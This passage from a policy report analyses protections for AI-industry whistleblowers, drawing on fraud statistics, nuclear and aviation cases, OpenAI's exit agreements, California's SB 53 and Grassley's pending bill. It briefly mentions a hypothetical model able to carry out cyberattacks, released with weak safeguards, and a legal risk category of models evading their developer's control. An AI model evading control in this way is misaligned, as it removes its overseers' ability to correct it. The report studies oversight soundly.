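Advocates of whistleblower laws often cite a more impressive figure. Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide to drafting legislation, that whistleblower protections in other industries "surface 40% of fraud", compared with 16.5% for internal audits. They cite Katyal's law review article on private accountability.

Both figures match the *Report to the Nations on Occupational Fraud and Abuse* (2016), which is very probably their source. It is published by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body whose members investigate fraud and send it details of their cases. The 2016 edition analysed 2,410 cases, according to EisnerAmper's *Tips Still Top the List of Fraud Detection Methods* (2016). Tips exposed 39.1% of them and internal audits 16.5%, as Meaden & Moore's *ACFE Report* shows.

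The 39.1% includes tips from customers, suppliers and other outsiders. Some advocates leave this out. Whistleblower Summit's *Fraud Busting and Whistleblowers*, for example, credits employees alone with exposing 42% of frauds. Penn State's *Whistleblower Anonymity and Protection* gives a similar figure, 42.2%, for tips from all sources in ACFE's 2014 edition.

The newest edition, ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), allows a better estimate. It covers 2,402 fraud cases from 143 countries and territories, investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, and 55% of the tips came from employees, so employees exposed about 24% of the frauds. Another 14% of tips were anonymous. Even if employees sent all of those, their share would rise only to about 30%.

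A bigger problem is that ACFE counts "occupational fraud", in which someone uses their job to enrich themselves at their employer's expense, for instance by sending the company fake bills. The employer is the victim and usually wants to know. Of the whistleblowers who did not use a formal channel, 32% went first to their direct supervisor, which makes sense if a colleague is stealing from the firm but less sense if the supervisor ordered the false report. Galatis and Pierson told their employers something the employers did not want to hear, and ACFE's percentages are of very little use for estimating how often that works.

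ACFE also acknowledges that its data do not represent all fraud. Its members can only submit frauds that somebody detected and hired an examiner to investigate. Nobody knows how many others there were, so "40% of fraud" means 40% of the frauds that examiners investigated and chose to describe.

ACFE also found that only 11% of the frauds involved no attempt at concealment. Perpetrators created fake paper documents in 39% of cases and fake electronic ones in 28%. TEPCO and Ranbaxy were unusual in their scale and stakes, but making up records is a common way to hide misconduct.

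Tips also tend to come late. Frauds exposed by a tip had typically run for 12 months, compared with 6 months for those caught by surveillance or monitoring. The comparison is imperfect because monitoring may catch simpler frauds, but a regulator that relies on insiders should expect to hear about many problems only after they have gone on for some time. Reporting channels may shorten the delay. Frauds typically lasted 11 months at organisations with a hotline or similar channel and 17 months at those without, though organisations that set up hotlines may also be better run in other ways.

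### How often employers retaliate

Among the employees in Dyck and colleagues' sample whose names became public, 82% said that their employer had dismissed them, pushed them out or significantly changed their job, but that is only 14 of 17 people. The figure is based on the employees' allegations, which their employers may have disputed.

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) found a somewhat lower rate. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one from the Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy group, and one from Wikipedia. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. They include John Barnett, the quality manager who complained about Boeing's 787 factory. For each case, Beri spent roughly 90 to 180 minutes reading interviews, news reports and academic articles, and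 filled in 58 fields.

| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Unfair dismissal | 20–30% |
| Death threats | 13–23% |
| Whistleblowing harmed the person's career | 43–57% |
| Whistleblowing helped the person's career | 17–30% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
| Had a moral motive, at least in part | At least 87% |
| Had a grudge | At least 33% |

The ranges reflect gaps in the record. Seventeen people definitely suffered retaliation, and the sources did not settle three more cases, so the true share is between 17 and 20 out of 30. The ranges are a sensible way to present patchy evidence, but they leave out the much larger uncertainty from having only 30 cases.

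Retaliation can damage a person's health as well as their career. Beri and Baker cite a study by Kesselheim and colleagues (2010) of 26 people who had brought qui tam suits against drug companies. Half of them reported stress-related health problems, such as panic attacks and insomnia. The whistleblowers gave integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives, although they stood to win a lot of money. People like to think well of their own motives, so these answers warrant some scepticism.

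Only four of the 30 whistleblowers sought anonymity, and all four leaked to journalists or to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes secret documents. Two of the four later lost their anonymity. These cases give almost no indication of how many people would use an anonymous channel run by a regulator. Beri and Baker also acknowledge that anonymous whistleblowers are less likely to end up on lists of famous ones. In Dyck and colleagues' sample, which was not limited to famous whistleblowers, 37% of employee whistleblowers hid their identity.

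### Why famous cases mislead

Beri and Baker's sample also leaves out people whose reports went nowhere, because such people rarely become notable. This is selection bias, since a case's chance of entering the sample is related to what the researchers want to measure.

Relying on well-known cases could greatly exaggerate how common retaliation is. Suppose that 1,000 employees report a problem and 200 of them (20%) suffer retaliation. Because retaliation leads to lawsuits and news stories, suppose also that 10% of those 200 cases become publicly known, but only 1.5% of the other 800. That gives 20 known cases with retaliation and 12 without. A researcher who studied only the known cases would find a retaliation rate of 62.5%, in the middle of Beri and Baker's range, although the true rate was 20%. These numbers are invented, and a sample of famous cases can't show whether the real rate is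 higher or lower than 20%.

Another bias works in the opposite direction. Dyck and colleagues point out that people who speak up have usually decided that doing so is worth the consequences. Someone with a sick child and a work visa may expect much worse treatment and keep quiet. The consequences that researchers observe are therefore probably milder than those that silent employees would have faced. Neither study can show the net effect of the two biases.

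Selection also affects any conclusion about what makes whistleblowing succeed. Half of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied first reported internally, but at least 83% made their final report to someone outside. Successful internal reports are easy to miss, because an employee whose manager promptly fixes the problem never needs to make a second report, and no journalist writes about it. The figures therefore don't show that going outside works better. The 787 employee who told a manager in 2024 about a skipped test, which Boeing then reported to the FAA, came close to being an internal success that the public never heard about.

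The study by Dyck and colleagues has a similar gap. They could not observe frauds that nobody caught or that a company's board stopped early. They also can't tell how many frauds never happened because managers feared an employee would talk. If whistleblowing helps mainly by deterring fraud, counting exposed frauds misses most of its benefit.

### How many reports turn out to be right

Regulators worry about the opposite problem, that they will receive too many mistaken or malicious reports to handle. The SEC is the extreme case. It pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information, and in its 2024 financial year it received about 24,980 tips and gave awards to 47 people, or about one person for every 530 tips. The SEC's programme had a staff of only 30 to 50, according to a source cited by Beri and Baker, so each person would have had to handle at least 500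 tips a year.

A tip can be accurate and still earn nothing if the SEC already knew about the problem or decides not to pursue it. Investigations can also take years, so the 47 awards mostly relate to earlier tips. But some people do abuse the system. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) notes that the SEC's report to Congress for 2025 drew attention to frivolous claims for awards.

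Safety reports, which usually carry no reward, seem to be more reliable, judging by the NRC's confirmation rate of about 36%. An agency that gets one useful report in three is doing well, considering that the other two may still have come from honest people who didn't have all the facts.

The share of reports that an agency confirms also depends on how thoroughly it investigates. Japan's nuclear regulator confirmed almost no reports, and it had never used its power to enter a site to check one. If the trade ministry had closed Sugaoka's file after its first visit to the plant, his report would have been recorded as unsubstantiated. The FAA told an inspector at Northwest Airlines that his concerns lacked merit, even though one of its own teams had already confirmed some of them.

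Some reports, such as Salehpour's warning about fatigue in the 787 and Brook Jackson's allegations about Pfizer's vaccine trial, remain unproven even after a serious investigation. No court ever tried Jackson's allegations. An unproven report can still be useful if it leads an agency to check something it had taken on trust.

False reports do the most damage when an agency believes them. Beri and Baker draw on work by the economist Givati, who argues that companies have less reason to obey the law if they expect to be fined anyway. In the earlier example, with inspectors and insiders both at work, a company that skipped a safety step lost $3.5 million on average. Now suppose that false reports give every company an additional, independent chance of receiving the same $100 million fine:

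| Chance of a fine from a false report | Average loss if the company takes the step | Average loss if it skips the step |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $3.5m |
| 5% | $5m | $7.3m |
| 20% | $20m | $18.8m |

If the agency wrongly fines 5% of innocent companies, the fines are plainly unfair, but the company still does better by obeying the rule; only at a higher rate, such as 20%, does it do better by breaking it. An agency would have to be very gullible to fine one innocent company in five. Many useless tips therefore do little harm to deterrence, as long as the agency has enough staff to sort through them and checks each one before acting on it.

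### Insiders who keep quiet

The hardest cases to count are those in which people knew about a hazard and told nobody who could act. Beri and Baker looked for evidence of these cases by noting, where they could, what the whistleblowers' colleagues had done. They also recorded what had discouraged the people who did eventually report. Fear of retaliation was a factor in at least 43% of cases, and doubt that anyone would act on the report was a factor in at least 40%. In at least 47%, the person stood to lose the respect or friendship of those around them.

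A law against retaliation addresses only the first of these. A regulator can partly address the second by investigating reports promptly and telling people what it found. It can do very little about colleagues who stop speaking to the person who made the report.

Studies that look only at whistleblowers miss misconduct that nobody reports, such as the rigged leak tests at Fukushima Daiichi. People at both TEPCO and Hitachi knew about the rigging, but it became public only ten years later, in the aftermath of Sugaoka's unrelated report.

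In 2007, TEPCO reported seven further cases of falsified data, which it had found by questioning its staff. Some employees had apparently known about the falsification for years and were willing to talk about it once asked. Legal protection and better procedures had not brought these cases to light.

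## AI company employees as a source of information

TEPCO's employees told the company about falsified data once it asked them. Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI had good reason to say nothing, because they could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign a contract with a non-disparagement clause, which forbade them to criticise the company. According to *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025), the clause had no end date and applied even to criticism based on public facts. The contract also restricted what former employees could disclose. Anyone who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, the shares or similar rights they had already earned.

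Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, refused the terms. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million, while Gantt, a Harvard law student, puts it at about $1.7 million. After the press reported the terms in May 2024, OpenAI apologised, said it would not enforce the clauses and promised to leave them out of future contracts.

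The apology did not change the law that had let OpenAI write the clauses. A court might refuse to enforce such a contract against a genuine whistleblower, but a former employee has to risk a lawsuit to find out. Other technology companies have enforced restrictive contracts. Meta used an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private tribunal, to stop its former director of public policy, Sarah Wynn-Williams, from promoting a critical book, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*

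In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns, and that whistleblower laws were little help because many of the risks were not yet regulated. They asked companies to offer a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body.

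Lawyers for OpenAI insiders also wrote to the SEC, the financial regulator, arguing that the company's agreements broke an SEC rule against contracts that stop people from reporting securities violations. In July, the press reported insiders' concerns that staff seemed to need permission before going to a regulator. OpenAI replied that it had never tried to bar such reports.

The complaint gave the SEC new information about the wording of the contracts, which the agency could compare with its own rule. The letter mostly gave the public an opinion about danger and a request for better channels. Neither is known to have given a government specific information about a model, though some employees may have done so privately. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, said in June 2025 that AI whistleblowers had come to him to say that "things aren't right", according to Whistleblower Network News'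 *Senator*.

### Two departures in 2026

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The Wall Street Journal identified the product as "adult mode". OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, an accusation she denies.

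Sayidali and colleagues treat the case as part of a pattern of silencing insiders, but they acknowledge that almost nobody can prove the dismissal was retaliation. The timing looks suspicious, as it did in Brook Jackson's case. But an executive who objects to a launch can also commit misconduct, and outsiders have seen too little evidence to tell which account is true. The executive is not known to have gone to a regulator, so the public learned mainly about an employment dispute.

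In September, Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic and wrote on X that AI could "kill us all in a decade", a warning quoted in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested, which suggests he was sincere. But his warning was a forecast, which an agency can't check the way the NRC could check Galatis's claims against the operators' logs.

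Coxon's warning still had some political effect. Within days, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, and WLRN reported that lawmakers were under pressure to respond to both men. President Trump called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax". The House had only one working week left before its break, which would last until after the midterms. An insider's opinion can put a subject on the political agenda, but officials need to know of a specific problem before they can order a company to fix it.

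### Dangers that break no law

American whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking. They can cover an accusation of copyright infringement, like the one Suchir Balaji made against OpenAI, at least if the person takes it to the right body, but they may not cover a warning that an AI model is dangerous.

In an example from Bullock and Arnold, a company's tests show that its new model can, with a little coaxing, plan and carry out cyberattacks that would cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. The company releases it anyway, with safeguards that employees think are easy to get around, and publicly misdescribes the tests. A prosecutor might find a crime to charge after a disaster, but an employee who wants to warn an agency beforehand can't be sure that the company has broken any law, and so can't be sure of whistleblower protection.

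Sayidali and colleagues imagine an OpenAI employee who saw the risk of the Hugging Face attack in advance and told a government body. They conclude that it is unclear whether current law would have protected that person.

One solution is to protect employees who report a "substantial and specific danger", even if nothing illegal has happened. The law for US federal employees already uses this test. Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* notes that Illinois applies a similar one to all employees in the state. But the test does not cover everything that worries AI researchers. Iskander Haykel of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, told Transformer that unusual risks, such as those from AI's powers of persuasion, might not clearly count as dangers to public health.

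### The laws compared

The table compares the three main laws in force with Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Congress has not passed.

| Law | Who it protects | What they may report | To whom | Protection or remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Employees in California | Violations of any federal, state or local law or regulation | A government agency or the employer | The right to sue, with a presumption of retaliation if punishment follows within 90 days |
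| California's SB 53 | Californian employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Violations of SB 53, and specific and substantial dangers from a "catastrophic risk" | The attorney general, federal officials or certain colleagues | A ban on retaliation, which contracts cannot override |
| EU whistleblower directive | Employees, contractors, former staff, job applicants and others | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | The employer, the authorities (including the AI Office) or, as a last resort, the public | A presumption of retaliation, and a ban on waivers |
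| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | Current and former employees and contractors | Violations of federal law involving AI, failures to deal with a substantial and specific danger, and security lapses | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress or managers | The job back, double back pay, damages and legal costs |

SB 53 was meant to fill the gap in California's general law, but its definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. Gantt explains that the risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. It must also arise in one of a few listed ways, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. A chatbot that contributes to users' psychotic episodes would probably not qualify, even if it harmed many people one at a time.

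Employees must also work out for themselves whether their job makes them "responsible" for the risk of critical safety incidents under the law. A safety tester probably qualifies, but an engineer who maintains the company's servers and notices that model weights are poorly protected may not. Contractors and outside auditors do not qualify. *California's hi-tech whistleblower law falling short* (Khalid, 2026) reports that some campaigners think lawmakers weakened SB 53 so much that it no longer protects AI whistleblowers effectively.

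SB 53 makes the older law more useful than this criticism implies. A large developer that breaks its own published framework also breaks SB 53, so section 1102.5 should protect any Californian employee who reports the breach, whatever their job. This does not help an employee who reports a danger the company never promised to address.

The European directive protects more kinds of people than the Californian laws do, and it is the only one of the four that protects some disclosures to the press. In November 2025, the AI Office opened a secure reporting tool. Koch, who helped the Office develop it, calls it the world's first whistleblowing channel specialising in AI. Most frontier developers have their headquarters in California, however, and an engineer in San Francisco could send the AI Office a report but might struggle to use European employment protections against an American employer.

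### Grassley's bill

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The bill would protect people whose reports turn out to be wrong, as long as they reasonably believed them. It would also stop companies from using contracts to remove these rights or to force employees into arbitration first.

A worker who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor under the same rules and burdens of proof as AIR21, the aviation law. If the department had not decided within 180 days, the worker could go to federal court and ask for a jury. This might have shortened the seven-year wait of John Barnett, the Boeing quality manager.

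Under the bill, a worker must complain to the Department of Labor before suing, and would apparently have only 90 days to do so because the bill borrows AIR21's procedure. Some descriptions make the time limits sound more generous. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) says that the bill proposes a six-year period for claims, but that period applies to the lawsuit.

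The bill would also have done little for Kokotajlo, although the dispute over OpenAI's contracts helped inspire it. It protects reports to officials and managers but not statements to the press or the public, so OpenAI could still have asked him to promise not to criticise it publicly, as long as he remained free to talk to the government. Coxon's thread would not have been protected either, because he addressed the public and did not describe a specific danger.

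The dismissed OpenAI executive might have had a stronger case, because the bill covers objections raised inside a company. She would first have to show that she reasonably believed the company was failing to deal with a substantial and specific danger, which seems possible for a risk to children. If she also showed that her objections contributed to her dismissal, OpenAI would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

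The EU has a channel for receiving reports, but the bill creates no office or hotline for them. The Institute for Law & AI recommends creating one, partly so that people would know where to report. Without one, an engineer would have to guess which agency might understand the problem.

The bill has broad support but has made little progress. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced a House version, and 22 groups wrote to the chair of the Senate committee responsible for the bill, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office. LegisLetter's *S. 1792* lists no committee action as of June 2026. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

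In late September Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a Senate shortcut that fails if a single senator objects. A bill to require emergency shutdown switches for advanced AI had failed this way earlier that month. Republican Rand Paul objected that Congress should first understand the technology better, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Grassley's attempt also failed, since The Legal 500 described his bill as still pending on 5 November. Like the FRONTIER Act, it will lapse unless Congress passes it before January.

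The two bills would work better together. The FRONTIER Act would give the government reports and audits but has no whistleblower channel, while Grassley's bill would protect people who say that a report or audit is wrong. Obernolte sponsors both, so he does not seem to object to protecting whistleblowers, even though the FRONTIER Act leaves them out.

### What the companies promise their staff

Companies can also promise protection themselves. OpenAI published its "Raising Concerns Policy" in October 2024, after the dispute over its contracts. Transformer criticises the policy for giving few specific guarantees and for sending reports through the company's legal team, which would also defend OpenAI if a complaint led to a lawsuit. Employees might reasonably hesitate to give that team evidence.

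Anthropic renounced non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements in July 2024, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025). In December 2025, Anthropic published a policy for staff who suspect violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous models. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) describes the disclosure as partial. Such a policy can help an employee who sees Anthropic break its rules, but it is less useful to one who thinks the rules are too weak.

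AIWI, a nonprofit that Koch founded to support AI whistleblowers, also rates how open six developers are about their policies. AIWI's *AI Companies* says Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and xAI confirm they have a policy but have not published it in full. AIWI counts only OpenAI's policy as public. These ratings measure openness, so a company with an excellent private policy would still score badly.

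None of the six companies publishes how many reports it receives or what happens to the people who make them. It is reasonable to ask for this, since a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies found that 54% published statistics on whistleblowing. The EU's Code of Practice also lists publishing a whistleblower policy as an example of a healthy approach to risk. Google and xAI have signed the code, but the example does not oblige them to publish anything.

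A policy can't help employees who don't know about it or don't trust it. AIWI's interviews suggest that many insiders do not understand their company's system. One person who answered its anonymous survey expected "subtle, indirect consequences" for using official channels. AIWI does not say how many people it interviewed or surveyed, and its survey may have attracted unhappy employees. However, ACFE's data on hotlines also suggest that good channels matter. One AI company responded with a cease-and-desist letter when AIWI campaigned for companies to publish their policies. Koch would not name the company because he was still trying to work with it.

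### Why AI is different from the older industries

Galatis could compare Millstone's practice with its safety analysis, and Boeing's engineers could compare their simulator result with FAA guidance on how fast pilots react. AI has few such standards. If a model helps with a dangerous task in 3% of tests, an engineer may think the rate is far too high while a manager thinks it is fine, and there may be no rule to settle the question. Published frameworks give insiders a standard to use, but each company writes its own.

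Safety researchers are the AI company employees most likely to notice a danger, because their job is to look for hazards and report them. Ganz and Koch warn that an employer could therefore argue that such a report was ordinary work and did not legally count as whistleblowing. Boeing's authorised representatives were in a similar position when they raised concerns about MCAS with colleagues.

Outside evaluators have even less protection. Grassley's bill defines an employer as someone who pays a person for work. METR takes no payment from the developers it examines, so the bill would probably not stop a developer from cutting off METR's access after a METR employee reported concerns to the government.

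Pay in shares gives AI employees a strong reason to stay quiet. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it (roughly $245,000 to $317,000) in shares or similar rights. Even if nobody retaliates, an employee whose report damages the company may lose a lot of money.

Equity could also weaken the promise of double back pay. Suppose an engineer on $557,000 a year, half of it in equity, spends a year out of work after an unlawful dismissal. If a court doubled only the lost salary, the award would be $557,000, the same as the engineer would have earned by staying. If back pay included equity, it would be about $1.1 million. Ganz and Koch think courts would probably let employees recover lost equity, but they want this written into the law. But equity can also make speaking up easier, because someone who has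 already sold valuable shares can afford to lose a job.

Many AI employees in the United States are not citizens, and some hold visas that depend on their job. Dismissing those workers can threaten their right to live in the country, and they may then have to fight a retaliation case from abroad. Ganz and Koch propose letting them stay temporarily if there is reasonable cause to believe their account. Grassley's bill does not do this, though a court might be able to order an employer to give them their job back.

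The older industries also had agencies that could judge a technical report, though they sometimes judged badly. The NRC had engineers who understood cooling systems, and it had the power to order changes at Millstone. An AI company employee in California can write to the state attorney general, whose office may have nobody able to tell a dangerous test result from a harmless one. Ganz and Koch want any agency that receives such reports to have technical experts, or ready access to them. An agency without that expertise would probably have to ask the company whether the employee was right.

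### Trade secrets, leaks and mistaken alarms

Companies worry that employees could give away trade secrets and call it whistleblowing. The Institute for Law & AI takes this concern seriously. If the law protected every disclosure about a frontier model, a company could hire a rival's engineer and get the rival's methods or even its model weights. Developers would then have less reason to pay for research that competitors could take.

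This is a strong argument against protecting disclosures to just anyone, but Grassley's bill covers only reports to officials and within the company. Officials also rarely need the most valuable secrets. To show that a developer ignored a bad test result, an employee could hand over the result and the emails about it without revealing how the company trained the model.

Whistleblowers face some risk from trade secrets law. Federal law gives them immunity for showing secrets to an official only when the purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An engineer who sent an agency confidential evidence of a legal but serious danger might therefore face a trade secrets claim. Grassley's bill protects only "lawful" acts and does not mention trade secrets, so a company could argue that the bill does not cover such a disclosure. Congress could fix this by extending the immunity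 to every report the bill protects, as Ganz and Koch recommend.

A report to the government could also leak, and a description of a security hole or a dangerous capability would help an attacker. Grassley's bill would let an employee send such a report to any of the 535 members of Congress, and not all of their offices are equipped to protect it. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that a secure official channel might ease this concern, especially if it were the only protected route. But Boutris and Peters needed Congress because their own agency would not act, so it would be safer to create a secure channel and encourage employees to use it first, while keeping Congress as an alternative.

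The risk of leaks also has to be weighed against the security problems that insiders might expose. Grassley's bill specifically protects reports of lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI. An employee who reports that too many people can copy a model's weights may prevent a much worse leak than any the report could cause.

Mistaken alarms are harder to handle in AI than in the older industries, because experts disagree about what many test results mean. Grassley's bill could also attract a great many reports that someone would have to read, because it covers almost any employer and defines artificial intelligence very broadly. It might protect a hospital worker worried about diagnostic software as well as an engineer at OpenAI. Gantt considers this breadth an advantage, and the hospital worker's concern may well be valid.

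The bill requires that a belief be reasonable and a danger "substantial and specific," which should discourage the vaguest complaints. The burden of other mistaken reports depends mainly on who checks them. An agency with its own experts and access to the model might settle a claim about a test by rerunning the test. Japan's nuclear regulators, by contrast, spent two years sending questions to TEPCO.
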